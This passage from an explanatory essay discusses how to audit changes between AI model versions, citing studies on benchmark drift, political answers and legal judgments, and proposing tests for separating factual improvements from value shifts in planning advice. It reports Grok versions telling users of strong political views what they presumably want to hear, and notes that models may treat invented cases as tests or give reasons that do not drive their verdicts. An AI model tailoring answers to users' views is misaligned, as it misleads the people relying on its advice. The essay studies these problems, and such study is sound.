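For five days, Opus was more neutral about all four administrations, and comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" were about twice as common. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what caused it. Vasilyev identified those days only after seeing the data, which could exaggerate the effect. But a simpler comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it still found significant differences in 11 of the 12 quantities tested.

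An office that tested Opus 5 on one of those five days and Opus 5.5 a week later would have compared the new version with an unrepresentative baseline. Spreading each version's runs over several weeks makes this less likely.

### How far scores move between generations

The weights of open models don't change after release, so an auditor can be sure which version produced an answer. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. All twelve models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safety, in three prompt formats.

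Benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. If accuracy had stayed the same and each answer had been an independent draw, the average change would have been 2.2 points. Of the changes, 47.5% were declines.

The published scores moved by an average of 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen. On one test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. A comparison that skipped the middle generation would have shown a gain of about 2 points and missed both larger changes.

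Some of these changes may come from the test format. Fan and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, and in one of the three formats their program took the last option letter it found. A model generation that reasoned for longer might have reached the limit before giving its answer. Removing the results with many unreadable answers left the average at 8.25 points, but this check would miss cases where the program read a letter from an answer that was cut off.

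All five benchmarks have answer keys, and two of the keys come from simple rules applied to the datasets' labels. The results are therefore more about scores than judgment. Still, they undermine the assumption that one version's safety or fairness score also applies to the next version in the same line.

### Drift that depends on who is asking

An audit that asks every question as an anonymous user can miss a change in how a model responds to particular people. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) found such a change between xAI's Grok 3, tested in February 2026, and Grok 4.3, tested in July. Scripted users revealed their politics over several turns, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The five kinds of user ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, with 50 conversations for each.

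GPT-5.5 graded the answers that took a position, from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). An answer that only listed the arguments on each side counted as a refusal.

| User | Grok 3: share taking a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share taking a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
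| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 tended to tell strongly liberal users what they presumably wanted to hear, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers near the middle of the scale. Grok 4.3 still gave strongly conservative users answers close to their own view, and it answered these users more often than Grok 3 had.

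If refusals count as 5, the midpoint, the overall average barely moved, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Most answers were refusals, so counting them as neutral pulls both averages toward 5. Without refusals, the averages are about 5.7 and 3.6. That difference would have alerted an auditor to a change, but neither way of scoring shows which users were affected.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that Grok became more conservative. Moderately liberal users got the same average answer from both releases, and moderately conservative users got a less restrictive one from Grok 4.3. The clearest change was in answers to strongly liberal users, but Grok 3's average for them comes from only 34 answers, 28 of which came after the second request for a direct answer. Its average for strongly conservative users comes from two answers. Timoneda preregistered the main study, but the February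 conversations took place before it and were not part of the preregistered plan.

Like Grok, Claude Opus 4.8 treats users differently. In Timoneda's main experiment, it took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. An update could change that pattern too without changing the average across users much.

Similar overall rates can also hide differences in when a behavior occurs during a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the chat interface. GPT-4o's suggestions came mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. This difference matters for someone whose delusions are getting worse.

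For the planning office, the people asking might be developers and neighbours. Suppose the old version recommends approval in 60% of cases whoever asks, while the new version recommends it in 75% of cases when a developer asks and 45% when a neighbour asks. If equal numbers of each ask, the overall rate is still 60%.

Detecting a difference between the two groups' changes takes more data than detecting a change in the overall rate. If half the applications come from each group, that difference has twice the standard error of the overall change, so the office would need four times as many applications to detect an effect of the same size. It can reduce this number by comparing the two voices on the same cases, submitting every application once in each voice with identical facts.

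### Evidence that values stay much the same

Some studies suggest that successive versions keep similar values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored every model and person on ten dimensions, such as tradition, security and independence. Most models' scores were close together, at the edge of the human range or beyond it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, released about two years apart, resembled the same human type out of five, and GPT-4.1's answers were slightly less spread out.

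*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 personas. It concluded that version updates had little effect on how much of the political spectrum the answers covered. But two versions can cover equally large parts of the spectrum and still take different positions for a given persona.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' moral judgments differed from those of a human sample, and that the differences were larger for more capable models. Newer versions are usually more capable, so their judgments may be further from people's than those of the versions they replace. But this is an inference from comparing many models, and it doesn't establish what happened in any particular update.

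A model's value profile can stay stable while its answers change, partly because the profile is much coarser than the answers. A profile with ten dimensions averages over thousands of questions, so changes in individual verdicts can cancel out. It also has no dimension for acceptable flood risk, so a new version of a planning model could become much stricter about floods while its position on "security" hardly changed.

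Much of the stability in Vasilyev's results probably arose because the chatbots were running the same version for most of the month, so it is closer to a long null test than to evidence about updates. When the system behind the interface did change, the judgments often changed within a day. *Changing Tunes* also associates many of its shifts with new releases. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed twelve models almost daily. According to Vasilyev's summary, it found both gradual drift and sudden steps, and only some of the steps coincided with known updates.

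The audits differ most in the direction of change they found. GPT-4 gave opinions far less often in June 2023 than in March, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more often. The models in *Changing Tunes* hedged more over 36 weeks, but the share of Grok's answers on abortion that took a position rose from about 13% to 20%. Newer versions are not consistently more cautious, so an office has to test the particular update it is about to adopt.

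### What observation cannot show

None of the outside audits can establish why a model changed. Timoneda notes that the change in Grok fits public statements by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, but it could be deliberate or a side effect of other training. With an open model, an auditor can at least rule out changes to the surrounding software. But the generations that Fan and colleagues tested differed in training data and training method, and some also differed in size. Separating these causes would require intermediate versions that the developers haven't released.

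Chatbots are especially hard to audit because a company can add a hidden system prompt, filters or a router that sends some conversations to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and suggested outside help only one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI's documentation describes the API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, so these additions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't check whether the underlying models were identical.

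The measured change in behaviour between versions also depends on the interface. GPT-4o showed about three times as much undesirable behaviour as GPT-5 in the chat interface, and close to six times as much, or more, through the API. Auditors should test the chat interface to learn what the public experienced, and use the API with a fixed system prompt to isolate the model.

Published system prompts help auditors narrow down the cause of a change. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 did not change during Vasilyev's experiment, so a new prompt is a less likely cause of the five neutral days. The weights, the routing or the serving software could still have changed. When an AI grader is used, a change in the grader could also explain the difference, unless the auditor scores both sets of answers together.

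### Saving answers before a version disappears

xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so the comparison with Grok 4.3 was possible only because Timoneda had kept the February conversations. Even so, the archive has gaps. It contains no conversations in which the user's politics were unknown, and nobody can now find out how Grok 3 would have answered such a user.

Baselines of this kind are rare. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most research on bias still tests a single version once. Even researchers who test several versions may not save enough data. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for each test, so their data can't show how many individual verdicts changed in an 8-point shift. Someone could rerun those tests because the models are open, but that would be impossible with a retired commercial model. Chen and colleagues published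 all their prompts and answers, so anyone can regrade the answers with a newer method.

Before its provider shuts down the old version, the planning office should therefore save:

- the full text of every memo, since a table of verdicts can't be recoded if the office later wants a category for conditional approval;
- the exact prompt, settings and date of each run;
- several runs of each application, spread over different days, so that it can still measure the old version's sampling noise;
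- runs in the voices of different users, including one who reveals nothing.

However, saved memos only cover the applications the old version was given. If the office later wants to see how that version responds when the application states the flood risk, it can test this only while the version is still available.

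## Telling an improvement from a change of values

Saved memos can show that a new version refuses more planning applications than the old one, but not why. If the new version reads flood maps more accurately, the planning office will probably want to follow its advice. If it reads them as the old version did but accepts less flooding, it has changed a trade-off that the council may want to decide for itself.

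### A verdict as a weighted sum

Suppose a version rates a scheme's benefit B and its risk R from 0 to 10, multiplies each rating by a weight *w*, and approves if the result is above a threshold *t*:

approve if w_B × B − w_R × R > t

A language model may not calculate anything like this internally, but the equation can describe the pattern in its verdicts. Say the old version rates the warehouse conversion's benefit at 6 and its risk at 4, gives both a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0. The score is 6 − 4 = 2, so it approves. Here are two ways a new version could come to refuse:

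| | Benefit | Risk | Weight on risk | Score and verdict | Score and verdict given the old ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2, approve | 2, approve |
| New version with a higher risk rating | 6 | 7 | 1 | −1, refuse | 2, approve |
| New version with double the weight on risk | 6 | 4 | 2 | −2, refuse | −2, refuse |

The verdicts alone can't show whether the rating or the weight has changed. Testing more applications wouldn't help, because a verdict depends only on the product w_R × R. A version that doubled all its risk ratings would give the same verdicts as one that doubled its weight on risk.

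Giving the new version the old ratings separates the two cases, as the last column shows. The version goes back to approving if only the rating had changed, but still refuses if the weight had changed. The doubled weight is a value shift, while the higher rating is an improvement if 7 is closer to the truth than 4 and a mistake if it isn't.

We can't tell from this swap whether the weight or the threshold changed. A version with the old weights and a threshold of 3 would also refuse the warehouse on the old ratings, since its score is 2. An application with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 6 would distinguish the two changes. Doubling the risk weight gives a score of −2 and a refusal, while the old weights give a score of 4, which is enough for approval even with the threshold at 3. Both changes are value shifts, but the higher threshold makes every scheme harder to approve, while the doubled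 weight affects only risky ones.

### Giving both versions the same facts

Ratings out of 10 are awkward to swap, because one version's 7 may mean the same as another's 4. Figures with units are safer. The office can ask each version to write a fact sheet for every application, with the yearly chance of flooding, the likely depth of the water, the number of homes and the expected traffic. It then gives both sheets to both versions, without naming their source, and tells the versions to treat the figures as settled. Suppose the approval rates for 100 applications are:

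| | Old version's facts | New version's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version decides | 60% | 54% |
| New version decides | 45% | 40% |

Approvals fall by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. The new facts account for 5 or 6 of those points, depending on which version decides, and the new way of deciding accounts for the other 14 or 15. If each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, the office can be fairly confident that the versions decide differently on the same facts, but not that the new facts mattered.

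The test assumes that a version accepts the figures it is given. A version that finds a 1% flood risk implausible may decide as if the risk were 3%. Asking each version to restate in its memo the figures it relied on will reveal some of these cases.

The swap also assumes that the sheet contains every fact that matters. If the new version's estimate of flood damage to old brickwork is higher, it will refuse more often on the same sheet, and the office may mistake this factual difference for a change of values. The swap doesn't isolate reasoning either. If the old version fails to subtract the warehouse's former lorry traffic, it will probably do so with either sheet. Correcting that error in the new version would be an improvement, but the office would count its effect in the 14 or 15 points it attributes to the new way of deciding.

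### Checkable questions inside an open one

There is no correct answer on whether to approve the warehouse, but parts of the memo do have correct answers, such as which flood zone the site is in or whether the traffic figures add up. The office can ask both versions these questions separately and score the answers. If the new version is more accurate, some of its refusals may be improvements. If both versions answer every question correctly and still disagree about the warehouse, their disagreement must have another cause.

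Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, found a disagreement of this kind in advice about contracts. They collected 158,388 decisions from five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer and fully compensate the other party for its loss. Some legal theorists see nothing wrong with this because they regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, while others regard it as a promise that money can't replace.

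Rizner reports, in a summary also titled *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, that every model calculated the point at which breach becomes profitable, about $2,001. But the share of cases in which they recommended breach ranged from 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 100% for GPT-5, with Gemini Pro at 71.3%.

Rizner suggests that the models may have different norms, since their arithmetic was the same. This is plausible, but the models could also have made different factual predictions, such as whether a breach would damage the client's reputation or lead to a costly lawsuit. To rule this out, the researchers would have to specify those consequences as well as the threshold.

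The advice also depended on details that made it harder to tell what the models valued. When a contract clause fixed the compensation in advance, the models advised breach more often, by 8.9 points on average. People respond similarly, apparently because they read such a clause as permission to pay and leave. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney raised its rate by 24.4 points, while the same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points. An office that changed its system prompt and its model together could therefore see a large shift in apparent values that the new model had not caused.

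This study compares models from different companies, not successive versions of one model, so it doesn't measure drift. It does show that two models can pass the same factual check and give opposite advice. But because GPT-5 recommended breach every time, the method couldn't distinguish it from a successor that gave promises even less weight.

### Estimating weights from invented cases

In a factorial experiment, the investigator builds cases from a list of attributes and varies each attribute independently. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses such cases to compare models with people. The number of possible cases is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. A model can judge all of them, while human respondents usually judge a sample.

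For the warehouse, four levels of flood risk, three numbers of homes, two outcomes for the historic frontage and two levels of traffic would give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 applications. With ten runs of each, the office would have 480 verdicts per version. It can then fit a logistic regression. Leaving out the frontage and the traffic for simplicity, this has the form:

log[P(approve) / P(not approve)] = a + b_H × homes − b_R × flood risk

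The coefficients b_H and b_R measure how strongly each attribute affects the verdict, and *a* reflects the threshold. Suppose the results, with flood risk in percentage points per year, are:

| | a | b_H | b_R | Homes that offset one point of risk | Risk at which 40 homes win approval half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 2% |
| New version, less random | −2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 | 2% |
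| New version, stricter on floods | −1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 20 | 1% |

The coefficient for flood risk has doubled in both new versions. In the less random version, every other coefficient has doubled too, so the trade-off is unchanged and only the variation between runs has shrunk. In the stricter version, it now takes twice as many homes to make up for each point of risk. The office should therefore compare ratios of coefficients rather than the coefficients themselves.

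The same approach works for less tangible values. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses scenes in which a speaker must comment on something a listener has made, such as a cake. Each scene gives the speaker's true opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight phrases. Since the opinion is given, the choice of phrase depends on how the model weighs honesty against kindness.

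The war crimes appeal in *Judge AI* had a factorial design. Besides how sympathetic the defendant seemed, Posner and Saran varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. The regression estimates show how each factor changed the probability of upholding the conviction, in percentage points:

| | Precedent supports reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
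|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | +15 | +35 |
| Law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

Precedent in favour of reversal should make upholding the conviction less likely, and it did for GPT-4o and the students. The judges became more likely to uphold it (+15), but with so few judges this could be chance. The judges' response to sympathy was statistically significant, even though sympathy had no legal relevance.

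The reasons given by the judges, the students and GPT-4o never included sympathy. Estimating the judges' weights by counting their reasons would have given sympathy a weight of zero. The same could happen with a model, so the office should estimate weights from changes in the verdict rather than from the considerations a memo lists.

This kind of regression assumes that the effects of the attributes add up. If a version accepts a flood risk only when the frontage survives, the equation needs an extra term for that combination. The regression also assumes that the version treats invented applications like real ones, an assumption that may not hold if the version recognises them as a test.

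The instruction a model receives also affects how it weighs competing considerations. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, while the people balanced the two. In *Judge AI*, telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account produced no measurable response to sympathy but eliminated its response to precedent. An office that estimates how much weight a version gives each consideration under one instruction therefore can't assume that the estimates hold under another.

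### Is stricter rule-following an improvement?

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, which 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and the judge must decide whether to apply Kansas or Nebraska law. Kansas caps her compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000.

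Half of the cases were set in Wyoming, whose strict rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, which has a looser standard: the judge looks for the state most closely connected with the dispute and uses its law. The researchers treated this as the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for eight combinations in all.

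GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges seemed reluctant to limit the victim's compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law as defined in the experiment required it in 46%.

Posner and Saran also tested other models. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of its decisions and, like the judges, tended to avoid the cap. GPT-5 did not. Whether the change from 90% to 100% is an improvement depends on why GPT-4o didn't follow the law in the remaining 10%. GPT-4o made some errors in its decisions and written opinions, and removing those is an improvement on almost any view. But if GPT-4o sometimes avoided the cap so that an injured person would be fully compensated, then GPT-5 gives less weight to that concern, which is a change of values.

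GPT-4.1 is easier to classify. It followed the law in 50% of its decisions, but the factorial design shows that these decisions were not random. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, so it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. In half of the Wyoming cases, this choice imposed the cap when the correct rule would not have, so a bias toward compensating the victim can't explain it. GPT-4.1 probably misapplied the rule, and a later version that applied it correctly would be better at the task.

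Even what counts as an error is disputable in South Dakota. The legal text says only that the state where both people live is "likely" to be the right one, and it lists other factors, so Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who chose the state of the accident was necessarily wrong. Some judges gave reasons, such as the victim's long treatment in a Kansas hospital. If those judges were using their discretion legitimately, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the experimenters' reading of the standard.

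Legal philosophers disagree about whether following rules more strictly is an improvement. Formalists hold that judges should apply the rules as written, so for them GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o. Legal realists hold that judges sometimes depart from rules for good moral or practical reasons, and that the law develops partly through such departures. In the war crimes experiment, students followed precedent more closely than experienced judges did. A realist can argue that experience teaches judges when a rule leads to injustice, and that if so, a stricter model is worse. A formalist can reply that the judges were swayed by something they were legally required to ignore.

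Both studies were designed mainly to compare AI models with human judges, and neither is a clean comparison of versions. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the two differ in more than their training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 92% and 100%, are a closer comparison because both reason. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o but scored 40 points lower, which doesn't fit Posner and Saran's conclusion that models are clearly moving toward strict rule-following.

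### Showing the old version the new one's arguments

If the new version refuses because it noticed something the old version missed, pointing this out to the old version should change its verdict too. Suppose the new version's memo explains that the only road to the warehouse floods before the building does. If the old version refuses after reading this, it had probably overlooked the road. If it restates the point accurately and still approves, the two versions may weigh that point differently.

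Models can also change their answers just because someone argues with them, so the test needs a control. The office could ask the old version to write the best case for refusal from the facts it already had. Suppose the old version approves 40 applications that the new one refuses. It switches to refusal on 26 of them after reading the new version's memos, and on 18 after reading the memos it wrote itself. Only the difference of 8 applications is evidence that the new version's memos contain something the old version had overlooked, and even that may reflect more persuasive writing.

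The office should run the test in both directions. If the new version goes back to approving after reading the old memos, it may have overlooked something as well. Guo's test, in which the later Claude version's critiques made a third model accept fewer papers, comes close to this design. But a critique that lists only faults will lower almost any reader's opinion.

The test assumes that the arguments in the memo led to the verdict. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner warned that a model's stated reasons may not motivate its decisions. If the new version refuses because it tolerates less risk and then writes a justification about the access road, the old version's reaction to that justification is little evidence of why the verdict changed.

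### Comparing versions of equal competence

When two groups of students score differently on a test question, the groups may differ in ability, or the question may favour one of them for some other reason. Test designers call the second case differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer. The office applies the same idea to the old and new versions by matching them on competence, then checking whether they still differ on the warehouse.

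Raw differences in answers are not differential item functioning in the usual sense, because they are not adjusted for an underlying trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) notes this limitation when it compares models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English.

A simple way to match is to look only at applications where both versions answered every checkable question correctly. Suppose this is true of 64 of the 100 applications:

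| | Old version approves | New version approves |
|---|---|---|
| 64 applications, all checks correct in both versions | 39 (61%) | 29 (45%) |
| 36 other applications | 21 (58%) | 11 (31%) |

Approvals fall by 16 points even where both versions had the checked facts right, so errors on those facts can't explain that fall. The larger fall among the other 36 applications may be partly due to the new version correcting the old one's mistakes or making new ones. The office can tell which by looking at which version got the checked facts wrong.

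A statistical model can use all the applications at once. If *θ* is a model's competence, as measured by the checkable questions, and N is 1 for the new version and 0 for other models, then for application *i*:

log[P(approve) / P(not approve)] = a_i + c_i θ + γ_i N

The term c_i θ allows the approval rate for the application to rise or fall with a model's competence. If γ_i is not zero, the new version differs from what its competence would predict. The office can't estimate this equation from two versions alone, because two levels of competence aren't enough to separate c_i from γ_i. It would need verdicts from many other models.

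The result also depends on which questions the investigator assumes are stable. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, so it attributes differences between languages to ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) instead tests whether difficulty changes with translation. On a mathematics benchmark, 48.3% of the questions differed in difficulty from their English versions, by an average of 1.14 on the log-odds scale. On a general knowledge benchmark, 31.8% differed, by an average of 1.50.

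The warehouse's fall from 70% to 40% approval is a shift of 1.25 on the same scale. Translating a mathematics problem can produce a shift of about that size without changing anyone's values. Differential item functioning therefore shows that something other than measured competence affects the answer, but the cause could be a value, an unfamiliar phrase or a skill that the checkable questions didn't test.

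Matching can also hide a change in values. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. If training changes competence and values together, the equation will count the change in values as a change in competence.

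### Changes in one direction, and the developer's intentions

A version that knows more than its predecessor should become more cautious on some topics and less cautious on others. If it becomes more cautious about flood plains, medicines, bank loans and rock climbing, a lower tolerance for risk is a simpler explanation than that it learned of a new danger in each. If its judgments on ten unrelated topics were each equally likely to shift either way, all ten would shift toward caution in only about one update in a thousand.

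Changes in judgment on unrelated topics can still share a factual cause. An old version that flattered its users may have underestimated the dangers of everything they proposed, and correcting this would make its successor more cautious on all of them. The office can test this explanation with cases where the old version is known to have overestimated a danger. More accurate estimates should make the new version more willing to approve these. If it refuses more of them than the old version did, its threshold for acceptable danger has probably changed.

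A shift in one direction may also come from a single value that affects judgments on many topics. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train models to have. Models would then rate disloyalty less severely in scenes about families, teams and employers, even though nobody meant to make them less loyal.

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. If the developer began asking for more caution in the specification when the new version came out, a value shift is likely and was probably intended. If the specification stayed the same and the new version follows it more closely, the developer has reason to call the change an improvement, but only by the developer's own aims, which the council may not share.

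This comparison assumes that the specification covers the question and that training produced the behavior it describes. A general instruction to respect the law could help explain GPT-5's strictness, and Posner and Saran speculate about such built-in guardrails. But a general instruction is unlikely to specify whether forty homes justify a 2% chance of flooding.

### Signals that need no answer key

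Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's own confidence can reveal which of its changed answers are worse. They studied six updates of small open models, using questions with known answers so that they could check the results. They looked for signals that predict a negative flip, in which the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Some signals came from one model, such as the probability it gave its chosen answer. Others compared the two models, such as how much more probability the new model gave its answer than the old model gave that same answer.

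On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was only a weak guide to negative flips without an answer key. Sheng and Lu found that, across all questions, the new model was less confident on a randomly chosen negative flip than on a randomly chosen non-flip 59% to 63% of the time in the five main updates. Guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to between 82% and 85% when they included only questions the old model had answered correctly, but selecting those questions requires an answer key. The figure for all questions is probably lower because low confidence is also common on questions that both models get wrong, which can't be negative flips.

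Signals that compare the two models sometimes worked better. In one Qwen update, one such signal fell only from 80% to 76% on a set of programming problems when the researchers included every question. On another programming set, it fell from 75% to 63% for the same update. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's better answers. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

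These results give little hope of identifying worse planning advice without an outside standard. The signals require access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. More importantly, the researchers needed questions with correct answers to find out which signals worked. A low-confidence verdict on the warehouse might come from a mistake or from evenly balanced arguments.

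### The objection that facts and values can't be separated

All these tests assume that an investigator can hold the facts fixed and attribute any remaining difference to values or reasoning. Many philosophers doubt that facts and values can be separated so neatly. Words such as "serious", "historic" and "overcrowded" both describe and judge a situation. Two versions might agree on every measurement of the warehouse's frontage but disagree about whether it is historic, and it isn't obvious whether that disagreement is factual.

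Values can also affect estimates. Someone who thinks missing a flood is much worse than raising a false alarm may want less evidence before reporting a high risk. The new version might write 3% instead of 1% for this reason, and swapping fact sheets would then make a difference in values look like a difference in facts. Values can affect the 0 to 10 risk rating in the first example even more, because it combines how likely a flood is with how bad it would be.

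The office can reduce the problem by describing the facts in more neutral terms. "A 3% yearly chance of 30 centimetres of water on the ground floor" leaves less room for judgement than "a serious flood risk". The office can also ask for a range of probabilities instead of a single figure and check similar estimates against past floods. If the new version's estimates for other sites are regularly too high, its 3% may reflect caution rather than better knowledge.

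The objection is harder to answer when the list of relevant facts has no natural end, but the office can see how its result changes as the list grows. In the earlier example, about 15 points of the fall in approvals remained when both versions had the same facts. Suppose the office adds the warning time, the cost of insurance and the damage floods do to brickwork. If the remaining difference drops to 4 points, most of what looked like a value shift came from factual beliefs. If it stays near 15, a difference in weights, threshold or reasoning becomes more likely, though some unlisted fact could still be responsible.

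So the objection is a reason not to label a single memo as purely an improvement or purely a value shift. The comparison is still useful, because the office can report how much of the change disappears under a stated description of the facts, and anyone who thinks the description leaves something out can add it and repeat the test.

### When better reasoning changes the values

People sometimes revise their values because they have thought harder, and training might have a similar effect on a model. Suppose the old version accepts a 3% flood risk for cheap rented flats but only 1% for expensive ones, and cannot explain the difference. The new version applies the 1% limit to both. This is a value shift as defined here, because the new version gives more weight to the risk to poorer tenants, but many people would also call it an improvement.

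On this view, an office that treats every value shift as a warning will preserve the old version's prejudices in the new one. Kirgis's results could also reflect an improvement, if more capable models give less weight to authority because they reason better about when it deserves respect.

Reasoning often rules out an old position without showing which new one should replace it. The old version treated tenants inconsistently, but a 3% limit for everyone would fix that just as well as a 1% limit. The choice between the two limits depends on how much safety is worth compared with cheaper homes. This is one reason consistency is weak evidence of quality.

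A link between capability and values doesn't show that a change in values is an improvement either. More capable models also differ from earlier ones in their training data and in what their developers rewarded. Kirgis acknowledges that the study can't identify which stage of training produced the differences. Greater skill at arguing would also let a model defend whatever values it had acquired.

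Better evidence would come from people who shared the old version's priorities. If they read the new version's reasons, find no factual error and change their minds, that is some evidence that the shift is an improvement in values. If the panel splits along its earlier priorities, only those who already leaned towards the new version's view have found its reasons persuasive. The office should also ask the new version for the strongest case for a 3% limit and show the panel that as well, since the agreement of people who would accept either argument is no reason to prefer one limit to the other.

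The office should record the change as a value shift and state the reasons for it, even when the new reasons persuade everyone. The council may welcome both a corrected flood map and a stricter flood limit. It can check the map against a survey, but it has to decide whether to adopt the limit.
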